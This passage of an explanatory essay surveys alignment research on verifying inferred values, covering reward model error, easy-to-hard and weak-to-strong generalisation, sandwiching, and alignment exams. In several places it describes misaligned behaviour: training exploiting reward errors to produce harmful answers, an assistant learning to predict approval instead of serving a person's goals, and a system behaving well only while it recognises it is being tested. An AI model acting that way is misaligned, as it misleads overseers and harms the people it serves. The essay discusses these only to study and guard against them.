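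In a post about the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Harmful answers in that style will hardly ever appear in the data, so a reward model can score them highly with almost no effect on its measured error. Training may then push the chatbot towards giving them.

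Collecting different data may not solve this. If the error limit is 1% and there are at least 100 bad policies, each with its own harmful style of answer, then every possible data distribution is unsafe as long as no answer belongs to two styles. The styles can't each make up more than 1% of the data, so at least one will be rare enough to cause trouble.

In RLHF, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained language model close to the original one. This helps somewhat. Training is guaranteed to improve the system if the reward model's error is small enough, but the required error can again be impractically small. Fluri and colleagues showed that the danger remains if, for every prompt, there is some bad answer that the original model is very unlikely to give. They expect this condition to hold for real language models, which put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of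 the possible answers.

These worst-case results show that a reward function can have a low error and still be dangerous, but they don't estimate how likely anyone is to infer such a function. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and describes the results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. It remains unclear how many real failures have this cause. But even a harmful error that is unlikely to come up by chance can matter, because training can find it, as it usually did with the biases planted in an AI judge.

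### From easy questions to hard ones

The theory leaves open what usually happens, and most experiments on this use factual questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They wanted to know how much of the benefit of training on hard questions they could get this way:

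supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

The three terms are a model's scores on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, and with no training on either. If those scores were 58%, 60% and 50%, training on easy questions would recover 80% of the gap between no training and training on hard questions.

The questions covered science, maths and general knowledge, and the researchers defined difficulty in several ways, such as school year, experts' ratings and the number of steps in the solution. Training on easy questions usually closed between 70% and 100% of the gap, often with only about ten examples in the model's prompt. Easy examples can be the better choice because people label them more accurately. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions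 than training on hard ones did.

The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. For university questions, examples meant for 13- and 14-year-olds recovered 74% of the gap, and even examples meant for 8- and 9-year-olds recovered 57%.

Hase and colleagues think that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. This would explain why so few examples are enough, but it also makes the result less encouraging for preference inference. A language model may have learned university physics from its training text, and it probably learned a lot about what people in general want from a pension, but it can't have learned what a particular office worker wants from hers.

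Later work found less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, defined difficulty by which questions language models get wrong. They collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of questions, then estimated the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

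This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry rule, with a model and a question in place of the two options. They sorted each set into ten groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on questions of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before training. This happened in both directions, so a model trained on hard questions could get worse at easy ones.

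Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that questions people consider hard are often no harder for language models, and that in some question sets, those with longer answers tended to be slightly easier. The hard questions used by Hase and colleagues may therefore have included many that were easy for the model. The two studies also measure success differently. Hase and colleagues compare easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compare easy training with no training, so a small gain could count as a success in the first study and a disappointment in the second.

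How hard a case is for people determines whether they can check it, and how hard it is for the method determines whether the method is likely to fail. For preferences, there is little reason to expect these two kinds of difficulty to be unrelated, because what makes a pension hard to judge also makes people's choices about pensions a poor guide to what they want. If the two kinds were unrelated, the cases people can check would include many that are hard for the method, and a test on them would be more informative than it looks.

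Judging answers may also carry over better than producing them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained reward models on easy tasks and used them to evaluate answers to hard ones. Kordi and colleagues summarise it as finding that reward models can generalise in this way even when language models trained directly on easy answers may not.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In the studies above, the training labels were mostly correct and the questions became harder. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a related problem, in which the questions don't get harder but the teacher makes mistakes. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. Since such systems weren't available, they used a small language model as the teacher and a large one as the student.

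The researchers trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels.

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student with correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that gave the same answers as its teacher would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

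On 22 sets of language questions, a student at the level of GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was only slightly weaker, but close to none of it with the weakest teachers.

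The third task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. It was the task closest to preference inference, and it had the worst result, with the students usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because some of the language questions were about ethics and the tasks differed in other ways. But it is a reason not to assume that results on factual questions will hold for preferences.

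The students partly copied their teachers' mistakes. When a student was much more capable than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during training, because the student was learning to match the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It traces the main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective, and recommends not training the student for too long.

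Burns and colleagues also warn that their experiment may be easier than the real problem. The large model's training text included many good answers by people, so it contained examples of the level of performance they were trying to draw out. A system that surpasses people may have knowledge that no text demonstrates, which may be harder to draw out with flawed labels.

### From one set of preferences to another

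Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran a similar experiment entirely on preferences. They used three sets of judgements about which reply is more helpful and three about which is less harmful. They trained a small reward model on one set, used it to train a larger model, and tested the larger model on unseen cases from that set and on the other two sets of the same kind.

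On the familiar set, the student's accuracy was on average 1.01 percentage points below what a large model could achieve with correct labels, compared with 6.37 points below on unfamiliar sets. A developer who tested only on the familiar set would have measured a shortfall about a sixth as large as the one on unfamiliar sets.

The weak teacher accounted for only 1.15 points of the 6.37-point shortfall, so most of it would have remained if the student had learned from correct labels. The students still beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 transfers to an unfamiliar set, because the teachers did badly there too. A method can therefore improve on its teacher in new conditions and still be much less accurate than on its original test.

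Le and colleagues reduced the average shortfall to 5.45 points by keeping the student's internal representations close to what they were before training, but this didn't work every time. Across three sets meant to measure helpfulness, one student trained this way did slightly better than its teacher on the familiar set, 4.69 points better on a second, and 2.61 points worse on a third.

The six sets were not ordered by difficulty, so this is evidence about unfamiliar cases more than hard ones. The sets also differed in their prompts, the style of the replies and the instructions to the judges, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The students may have correctly learned one group's idea of helpfulness, then been tested on the judgments of another group with a different idea.

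### Checkable cases are not a random sample

Hase and colleagues needed correct answers to score their models, so even the "hard" questions in their study were ones that people had managed to answer reliably. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to cases that are almost impossible to label reliably, such as unsolved scientific questions. Any test that uses reference answers has the same limitation.

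An inference about someone's preferences is easiest to check when people agree on the answer, the outcome comes soon and the stakes are familiar. Choosing lunch meets all three conditions. Someone who orders the wrong dish finds out within minutes, and has eaten thousands of lunches before. Inferences about pension choices are harder to check, because a pension pays out decades after the choice, people disagree about how much to give up for it, and most people have no earlier retirement to learn from.

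These differences also affect how well the inference works. The noisily rational choice model is plausible for choosing lunch, because people learn from their mistakes and can try something else the next day. People choosing a pension get hardly any feedback, so their choices may depend more on the design of the form than on what they want. The choice model is therefore likely to be most wrong in the cases that are hard to check.

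Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 decisions for someone, and people can check 900 of them. If it gets 95% of those 900 right, the total number of correct decisions could be anywhere from 855 to 955, depending on the 100 that nobody can check. Those 100 could easily matter more than the other 900 together if they include decisions about the person's pension, surgery and will.

Researchers can get some idea of how a method will perform on cases nobody can check by measuring how its accuracy changes as checkable cases get harder. They could compare its accuracy on choices whose outcomes come after a minute, a month and a year, or on questions where 99%, 80% and 60% of people agree. If accuracy falls steadily, they should expect it to fall further on cases nobody can check. If it stays level, that is encouraging, though it could still drop on cases harder than those they can check. Hase and colleagues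 found only a modest decline over the range they tested, and could not say whether it would get steeper beyond that.

Researchers could also use cases that were once hard to judge but can now be checked. Someone who retired last year can say whether the pension they chose 30 years ago was what they wanted. Researchers could give a method only the information available at the time and compare its recommendation with that judgement. The method must not have access to how things turned out, which is difficult to ensure with a language model trained on text about the last 30 years of the stock market. The retired person's preferences may also have changed since they made the choice.

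### Learning to predict the checker

Even a large and varied set of easy cases can't distinguish between two rules that agree on all of them. Suppose the office worker's assistant learns from her verdicts on its choices. It might learn to choose what serves her goals best, or what she would approve of when asked.

| Choice | Serves her goals better | She would approve of |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee or tea, after tasting both | Coffee | Coffee |
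| A direct bus or a slower one at the same price | Direct bus | Direct bus |
| A correct bill or one with an obvious mistake | Correct bill | Correct bill |
| A plain pension fund or a glossy one with higher fees | Plain fund | Glossy fund |

In the last row, both funds earn 5% a year before fees. The plain fund charges 0.5% and the glossy one charges 1.5%, a fee that appears only on page 40 of its brochure. She wants a comfortable retirement but hasn't read that page. After 30 years, $10,000 grows to about $37,500 in the plain fund and about $28,100 in the glossy one.

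The two rules get the same score on the first three rows, and they would still tie however many more drinks and bus journeys we tested. If the assistant has learned to predict her approval, it will recommend the glossy fund and she will approve, which will count as another success.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu analysed this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), which asks how people could get an AI system to report what it knows when they can't check the answer. Burns and colleagues describe the concern that a system trained on human judgements may become a *human simulator*, which outputs what a person would say instead of its own best prediction.

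Ordinary training can select the wrong rule. Suppose people's labels are wrong on 2% of the easy cases, in a predictable way. A rule that always gives the true answer matches 98% of the labels, while a rule that predicts the labels matches all of them. With enough data, a training process that rewards agreement with the labels will select the second rule.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they were imitating some mistakes. But larger students imitated fewer of them than smaller ones, even though larger models should be better at learning awkward patterns. The researchers think this may not last. There was no particular reason for their students to be good at predicting a small language model's errors, whereas future systems will have been trained on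 a huge amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting human errors.

Researchers can tell the two rules apart if they know something the checker doesn't. They could show people the two brochures without page 40, collect their verdicts, and see whether the assistant follows the verdicts or the fees. The fees are a good reference answer because the researchers can calculate which fund pays more, and the person has said she wants the money. This test is impossible when no one knows more than the checker.

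### Helping people judge harder cases

People can judge more cases when they have help. With page 40 and a calculator, the office worker could have compared the funds herself. Researchers working on *scalable oversight* look for ways to provide such help, for instance by having one AI system criticise another's answer, or by splitting a problem into parts that a person can check separately. Burns and colleagues point out that these methods usually rely on some structure in the problem, such as answers being easier to evaluate than to produce.

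Researchers can test whether this help works by using *sandwiching*. They choose a task that is too hard for a group of non-experts, give the non-experts an AI assistant, and have experts grade the result. In the pension example, the office worker and her colleagues would choose a fund with an assistant's help, and a financial adviser would check the choice. If help brings the non-experts' judgements close to the adviser's, researchers have some reason to trust similar help where no adviser is available. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it.

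*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, 2019) proposes studying debate as a way to help human judges before capable AI systems exist. Two debaters argue for different answers, and a person decides who is right. If people also play the debaters, researchers can see whether the judge chooses the true answer or the one that was argued better.

This could help a lot with preferences that depend on facts. The pension decision breaks down into a calculation, which anyone can verify, and the question of whether she wants more money when she retires, which she can answer. It helps less when the preference itself is the hard part. An assistant can work out that saving another $200 a month would let her retire three years earlier, but no expert can grade her answer about whether that is worth it. Helping her think about it may also change what she wants, and then it's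 hard to tell whether the assistant improved her judgement or just influenced it.

Sandwiching also shifts the selection problem to the experts, who must be able to settle the test cases. People would then have to assume that the help works equally well on questions the experts can't settle.

### Inferring some values from others

Most possible outcomes never happen to a person, so nobody will ever check most of what that person cares about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls predicting these values from a limited sample the *value generalization problem*, and he thinks it is easier than it looks.

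He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never met the cousin and has no record of how he behaves around scorpions. He infers this from more basic preferences that nearly everyone has, such as wanting to stay healthy. He thinks many of our values depend on more basic ones in this way, so a method that learns the basic values and has a model of how the world works can infer the rest.

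His main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. A standard IRL method might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. De Font-Reaulx instead calculates the value of a vaccination from the difference it makes to her chance of getting flu:

value of vaccination = (expected value if vaccinated) − (expected value if not vaccinated)

Suppose a woman values having flu at −10 and staying well at 0. If she believes the vaccine reduces her risk from 10% to 4%, vaccination is worth −0.4 − (−1) = 0.6 to her. If she learns she is already immune, it is worth nothing, and a method that has learned these values should predict that she won't get vaccinated. It can also predict that she would welcome an equally effective nasal spray, though she has never seen one. A method that had learned only that she likes vaccinations would get both cases wrong.

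This answers part of the problem well. It explains how we could use evidence from easy cases to learn something about unfamiliar ones, and it fits how people predict each other's wishes. De Font-Reaulx argues that it even covers unprecedented catastrophes, since these would destroy so many things people are known to care about.

But the scorpion case, though unfamiliar, is easy because everything the cousin cares about favors the same answer. In hard cases, basic values usually conflict. An elderly man may want to be safe and also want to stay in his own home. His family can know he has both wishes and still not know whether he would rather move into care after a fall. They also need to know how much each wish matters to him, but participants in the kidney study seemed to weigh such considerations differently from one day to the next.

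The method also has to account for what the person believes. If Miriam thinks the vaccine causes flu, the same basic value leads her to refuse it. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should then serve the wish she has or the one she would have if she knew the facts. He gives the example of someone who smokes only because they falsely believe smoking is harmless, which is a simpler version of Bob's case.

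A related experiment on language models gives some reason for caution about guessing which values go together. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its models should behave, and trained language models to follow one value at a time. They then measured how this changed the models' behaviour in thousands of situations where two values conflict. If a model sided with honesty in 60% of such situations before training on another value and in 70% afterwards, that pair of values scored 0.25, because the model had closed a quarter of the gap to 100%.

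The researchers then tried to predict these scores. The similarity between two values' verbal descriptions was almost no help, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activity when they applied each value gave a correlation of 0.45, where the maximum for this kind of prediction was about 0.89. The experiment shows that a plausible guess about how one value relates to another can predict almost nothing, so researchers need to test such guesses before relying on them. It doesn't refute de Font-Reaulx's claim about people, because it concerns values that developers train into language models. His proposal also relies on a person's beliefs about what will lead to what, rather than on similar wording.

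### Why failures are more informative than passes

If a method infers the wrong drink for the office worker, it doesn't always get her preferences right. Inferring the correct drink once doesn't prove that it always does, and how strongly that result supports the method depends on whether a bad method would have failed the same check.

In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured the same imbalance in tests of language models' answers. A program that fails a valid test has a bug, but one that passes may still have a bug the test didn't cover. The figures below are for two small models. Where a figure is a range, it covers both models and, for programs, three sets of problems.

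| Check | Rejected answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tests for programs | 100% | 20–67% | 82–91% |
| Rules that a logic puzzle's answer must obey | 100% | 73–78% | 35–56% |
| A language model looking for mistakes in maths | 96–97% | 44–46% | 9–13% |

A test can reject most wrong answers and still accept more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 programs, 940 wrong and 60 right. A test that rejects 88% of the wrong programs rejects 827 and accepts 113. It also accepts the 60 right ones, so about 65% of the accepted programs are wrong. These numbers are close to what Xu and colleagues found for one model on the hardest set of problems.

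The training method uses this imbalance by making rejected answers less likely and never treating an accepted answer as correct. With the smaller model, it raised the average share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%. A standard method that rewards every accepted answer reached 48.9%.

With preferences, a failed check is less conclusive than a failed program test, because the reference answer can be wrong too. If an assistant recommends the plain fund and the office worker objects, she may have misread the brochure. Testers have to find out which of them is mistaken before blaming the method. This is rarely difficult in simple cases, which is one reason to start with them.

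Suppose the assistant in the pension example is equally likely to have learned to serve her goals or to predict her approval. Choosing the right drink a hundred times leaves the chance that it serves her goals at 50%, because an assistant following either rule would have made the same choices. A choice like the one between the two funds is more informative. An assistant that serves her goals would always pick the right fund, while one that predicts her approval would pick it only 10% of the time. If the assistant picks the right fund, the chance that it serves her goals rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%.

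## Tests to pass before an AI acts on inferred values

People can learn more about an assistant from one well-chosen question, such as which of two pension funds to choose, than from a hundred easy ones. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of questions needed to determine whether a robot acts on a person's values. They compared this to a driving test that people could give any robot before letting it act.

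### What counts as passing

Brown and colleagues start with a person whose reward function R is known and a robot that already has a policy. The robot is *ε-aligned* if, in every state s,

(value of the best policy from s) − (value of the robot's policy from s) ≤ ε

Both values are calculated with the person's reward function, so this condition limits the robot's regret. It is stricter than a limit on average regret because it must hold wherever the robot starts. If ε = 0, the robot is exactly aligned.

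The test should be whether every policy that is best under the robot's reward function R′ is also best under the person's reward function R. Comparing R′ with R number by number doesn't work, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. It also isn't enough for the person's best policy to be a best policy under R′, because a robot that gives everything a reward of zero meets that condition and might do anything.

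To turn this into an exam, the researchers assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the colour of the square the robot is standing on. Let w′ be the robot's list of weights. Let Φ(s, a) be the total amount of each feature that the robot would collect, with later amounts discounted, if it took action a in state s and followed the person's best policy from then on. For every state, every action a that is best for the person and every action b that isn't, the exam requires

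w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

Each of these conditions divides the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side, called a half-space. The weights that pass are the ones in all the half-spaces at once. Writing the differences as the rows of a matrix Δ shortens the whole exam to

Δw′ > 0

If every row is positive, departing from the person's best policy for a single step always loses reward under the robot's reward function, R′. By a standard theorem, a policy is optimal if no single-step change improves it, so the person's best policy is also best under R′. Any action the person would reject is strictly worse under R′, so a robot that maximises R′ never takes it.

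A robot can fail this test and still be harmless. Suppose someone values coffee and hot chocolate at 1 each and tea at 0, while a robot gives coffee a weight of 2, hot chocolate 0 and tea 1. The robot always serves coffee, which is one of the person's two favorites, but it fails the test because it ranks tea above hot chocolate.

The number of questions testers need depends on what the robot can report. If it can state its weights, one question is enough. If it can only give the reward of a single state, testers need at most one question per feature. If it can only report which of two routes it prefers, each answer checks whether its weights satisfy one linear inequality. Many of these inequalities are redundant, and removing them can make the test very short.

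### Two questions about an island

One of the researchers' examples is a small island on a grid. The reward is 50 for reaching the green square, −1 for each white square, and −50 for each blue square, which is water. Two preference questions are enough here to test any robot that maximises a reward based on these colours. They check that the robot prefers finishing at the green square to visiting more white ones, and prefers crossing white squares to crossing blue ones.

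The routes in this example are invented, and the arithmetic ignores discounting. The first question compares a step onto the green square with a step onto another white one, so a robot passes if green − white is positive. The second compares a detour over three white squares with a shortcut through one blue square, so a robot passes if 3 × white − blue is positive.

| | Green | White | Blue | First question | Second question | Result |
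|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 50 | −1 | −50 | 51 | 47 | |
| Robot A | 5 | −0.1 | −1 | 5.1 | 0.7 | Pass |
| Robot B | 50 | −1 | −2 | 51 | −1 | Fail |
| Robot C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail |

Robot A's weights look nothing like the person's, but they lead to the same choices. Robot B has two of the three weights right and puts the colours in the right order. It fails because its penalty for water is too small, so it would wade through water to save two steps. A question comparing a single white square with a single blue one would not have revealed this. Robot C fails because it is indifferent to everything and the test requires a strict preference (0 is not greater than 0).

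Some robots can't report weights or preferences, so testers can only put them in a situation and watch what they do. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the situations. The first used *critical states*, where the best action is much better than the average one. This produced many redundant questions, and the number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function stayed equally simple. The second used the states behind the essential rows of Δ, which made the exam much shorter but let some misaligned robots pass. The third, and most accurate, followed a few informative routes and asked for an action at every step. It made only occasional mistakes but took more questions. Exams based on weights or preferences made no mistakes in these experiments.

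### When nobody can write down the person's values

Outside a grid, testers rarely know the person's reward function, so they have to build the exam from the person's answers. In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues had a simulated person compare pairs of drives and inferred the person's reward weights from the answers. They dropped any question where the estimated difference in value was below ε, since an ε-aligned robot could reasonably answer it differently, and then removed redundant questions. A robot passed if its answers to the remaining questions matched the person's. The best exams classified every robot correctly, and one used only six of the original 100 questions.

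The researchers judged each robot right or wrong by whether it agreed with the simulated person on a pool of more than 1,000 questions of the same kind. The result therefore shows that a short exam can usefully replace a long one, but not that the long one would detect everything that matters. The perfect exams were also the best of many that the researchers generated with different settings.

A pilot study with real preferences, supplied by the researchers themselves, reached an accuracy of at most 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers judged whether a reward function was aligned by checking whether a drive that was optimal under it seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", because a reward function can produce a sensible drive and still be wrong about situations that a sensible drive never reaches. Some of the exam's apparent mistakes may therefore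 be mistakes in the reference answers.

An exam built from inferred values also repeats any error in the inference. If engineers wrongly infer that the office worker prefers tea, a robot that brings her tea will pass and one that brings her coffee will fail.

### Two artificial worlds that cover every real one

A robot that passes a test in one environment might still fail in another. But Brown and colleagues proved that, in principle, two test environments are enough to guarantee ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function, even if the available actions and their effects differ.

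The proof uses gambles. Suppose a person's rewards, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 1 for coffee, 0.6 for tea and 0 for water. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, so that coffee forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and let ε be 1. The proof allows an error in each state's reward of up to

ε(1 − γ)/2 = 1 × 0.1/2 = 0.05

In the first test world, a robot that has tea can keep it forever or take a gamble with a 55% chance of coffee forever and a 45% chance of water forever. If coffee is worth 1, tea 0.6 and water 0, the gamble is worth 0.55, so an aligned robot should keep the tea. In the second world, the chance of coffee is 65%, and an aligned robot should gamble. A robot that does both must value tea between 0.55 and 0.65 on this scale. Each additional drink needs its own pair of gambles. The testers also need to check that the robot prefers coffee to water, since a robot that is indifferent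 to everything could give the right answers by chance.

An error of 0.05 at every step adds up to at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 over the whole future. At worst, the robot undervalues the best plan by 0.5 and overvalues the plan it chooses by 0.5, so it loses at most ε = 1.

This test is longer in practice than in theory. The testers must be able to build any world, including one that permanently commits a person to water. The robot must also give its entire policy to answer each of the two questions, so a problem with a million states needs about a million answers in each world.

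### What watching a robot can't prove

However, the same paper proves that if testers can only observe a robot's actions, no finite number of observations can show that it is exactly aligned. A robot that picks one of two drinks at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the right one ten times in a row. That chance halves with every further observation but never reaches zero, so there is always some chance that a badly misaligned robot has passed.

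The two results are compatible because the first assumes the robot is rational, meaning it always takes an action that is best by some fixed reward function of its own. Its choices in the artificial worlds reveal that function closely enough to limit how badly it can do elsewhere. Without that assumption, a correct action in one state doesn't prove anything about how the robot will act in another state, or in the same state at a later time.

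Real systems aren't perfectly rational in this sense, since they make errors that serve no goal. A system could also recognise the exam, behave well during it and behave differently afterwards. Either no single reward function describes such a system, or its reward function depends on whether someone is testing it, which is a feature the exam left out.

Missing features are a problem even without deception. An exam about pension funds might include only returns and fees, while the robot also favors glossy brochures. If the two brochures in every question are equally glossy, the robot can pass and then choose badly between real funds whose brochures differ. Brown and colleagues call the shared list of features their biggest assumption. They reply that a feature can be a very complicated function, such as one learned by a neural network. They add that other researchers have built robots that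 detect when a person's input doesn't fit their features and ask what is missing. They also expect an exam with an imperfect list to be useful. These replies are reasonable, but a useful exam still doesn't prove that the robot has the right values.

### Asking for reasons

A robot's choice in a familiar situation may be right for the wrong reason. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car that has learned from recorded journeys. In the recordings, drivers stop for a person walking two dogs, but no dog crosses the road alone. At least four different reward functions are consistent with these recordings.

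| What the car has learned to stop for | Person with dogs | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrians with dogs | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrians or dogs | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| Any object | Stops | Stops | Stops |

A test drive past a person with dogs can't show whether the car's inferred reward function gives enough weight to the dogs themselves. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024) uses a method in which the car explains the reward by listing how much each feature contributed. In its example, the car gives 0.5 to the combination of pedestrian and dogs, 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs and 0.1 to objects. A tester who thinks that dogs matter in their own right can see that 0.15 is too low, even if they have never thought of a dog crossing alone. The car then gives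 an explanation based on another reward function that fits the recordings. The tester says which explanation is closer to the right one, and the method updates its inference.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a perfect explanation from the tester would reveal all the weights at once. The tester reveals less by choosing between two explanations, but on average each choice halves the set of reward functions that are still possible, so seven choices rule out about 99% of them. The proof assumes random explanations, and Mahmud and colleagues say this may not hold in practice. The remaining 1% could include some of the most harmful reward functions, for the same reason that a low average error doesn't guarantee low regret.

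The tests used five simulated problems. Standard methods that learn from ranked examples ranked their training data almost perfectly but did much worse in new situations, and beyond a certain point, more examples of the same kind didn't help. Adding feedback on explanations usually helped. In the tested version of the dog problem, a car trained without explanations had an average penalty of 4.2. A car trained with explanations that gave the direction of each feature's effect had an average penalty of 2.0, as did a car with the true reward function.

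Another kind of explanation, though accurate, made the car perform far worse, with an average penalty of 15.6. It showed how strongly each feature affected the reward but not whether the effect was good or bad, so the method learned that dogs mattered but not whether the car should avoid them.

Mahmud and colleagues report no experiments with human testers. Their proofs assume that the feedback is correct, and in the 2024 paper they leave guarantees for testers who make mistakes to later work. Such mistakes are a concern because people often accept a plausible but false explanation, even of their own choices, though having to choose between two explanations should make this less likely.

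### When a robot has seen enough

A robot can also estimate for itself whether it has enough data to act. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) describes a hospital robot that learned to lift patients out of bed by watching demonstrations. Before using it, a hospital would want a limit on its regret, which is how much worse it might do than the best possible policy. Nobody can calculate that regret directly, because the demonstrator's true reward function is unknown.

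Their method samples many reward functions in proportion to their probability given the demonstrations. It calculates how much the robot would lose if each one were true, then takes the loss at, say, the 95th percentile. Financial analysts call this measure *value at risk*. An earlier approach used the worst reward function, however improbable, so its limit on the loss was often too high to be useful.

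The calculation at the start gave an 8% probability that coffee is better by 1 for the office worker, who chose tea on three mornings and coffee on one. A machine that serves tea loses 1 in that case and nothing otherwise, so its value at risk is 0 at the 90% level but 1 at the 95% level. A cautious machine should therefore watch for longer. If the next four mornings follow the same pattern, the probability that coffee is better falls to about 1%, and the machine passes at the 95% level too.

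Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a rule for when to stop asking for demonstrations. They measure regret on a scale that people can interpret:

normalised regret = (best value − robot's value) / (best value − value of acting at random)

A score of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than a robot acting at random. The user picks a limit, such as 0.1, and a level of confidence, such as 95%. The robot stops asking once its value at risk is below the limit. Because it works from a limited sample of reward functions, it uses a slightly higher score than the one at the 95% point.

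On a five-by-five grid, Trinh and colleagues found that the limits on regret came close to zero within five or six demonstrations, and the true regret was almost always below them. In their study with real users, robots reached the performance people had asked for without needing too many demonstrations or perfect ones. The same calculation can show which demonstration would help most. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it to choose questions that reduce the value at risk.

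A simpler rule, which Trinh and colleagues use as a baseline, is to hold back some of the demonstrations and stop collecting more when the robot reproduces all the held-back ones. This checks the robot only in situations that someone has demonstrated, whereas value at risk also covers what the robot would do in other situations.

However, value at risk is reliable only if the choice model is right. If the coffee machine was broken on all six mornings when the office worker took tea, the tea machine would still pass at the 95% level and serve her the wrong drink. A robot can use this kind of self-assessment to detect that it needs more data, but not that it is misreading the data it has.

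### What 300 cases without a failure show

Testers who don't want to assume a choice model or a rational robot can simply count failures. Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of cases. The chance that it gets through 300 independent cases without failing is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If testers check 300 cases and find no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures, the upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases, and below 0.01%, about 30,000. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

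The limit applies only to the kinds of cases tested. If all 300 cases are drink choices, the test gives no limit on the failure rate for pension choices. If testers spread the cases evenly over five kinds of decision, each kind has 60 cases, and the limit for any one kind is about 5%.

Test cases may not be independent if many come from the same person. If the aim is to show that the assistant works for other people, 300 mornings with one office worker are closer to one case than to 300. Ten choices from each of 30 people are better, but they still provide less evidence about new people than one choice from each of 300 would.

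The result is also weaker if the people checking miss failures. Suppose they notice only 40% of the assistant's failures because its wrong suggestions usually look plausible. An assistant that fails in 2.5% of cases would then appear to fail in only 1%, so 300 cases with no visible failures would support an upper limit of only 2.5% on the true failure rate.

Repeated testing is another problem. If developers fix a failure and run the same 300 cases again, they may have fixed only those cases. Fresh cases are better, but they don't help if developers can keep testing new versions until one passes by chance. A version with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 cases, so if developers test 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Testers therefore need to know how many versions were tested before the current one.

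Counting failures also ignores how severe each one is. A 1% failure rate is acceptable for serving drinks, where it means a wrong cup about once every three months, but not for lifting patients out of bed. When the worst failure is severe and can't be undone, 300 cases without a failure are far too few, and there may be no safe way to collect the thousands needed.

### One gate before action

Some people think an AI should have to pass a test before it acts on inferred values at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky described an ambitious version of this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. As a safeguard, he considered a "last judge", who would look at what the AI was about to bring about and could only approve or veto it.

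This idea leaves the judge with the hardest case, a future far beyond anyone's experience. The judge might be horrified by a good outcome because it is strange, or find a bad one attractive because the AI had learned to predict what people approve of.

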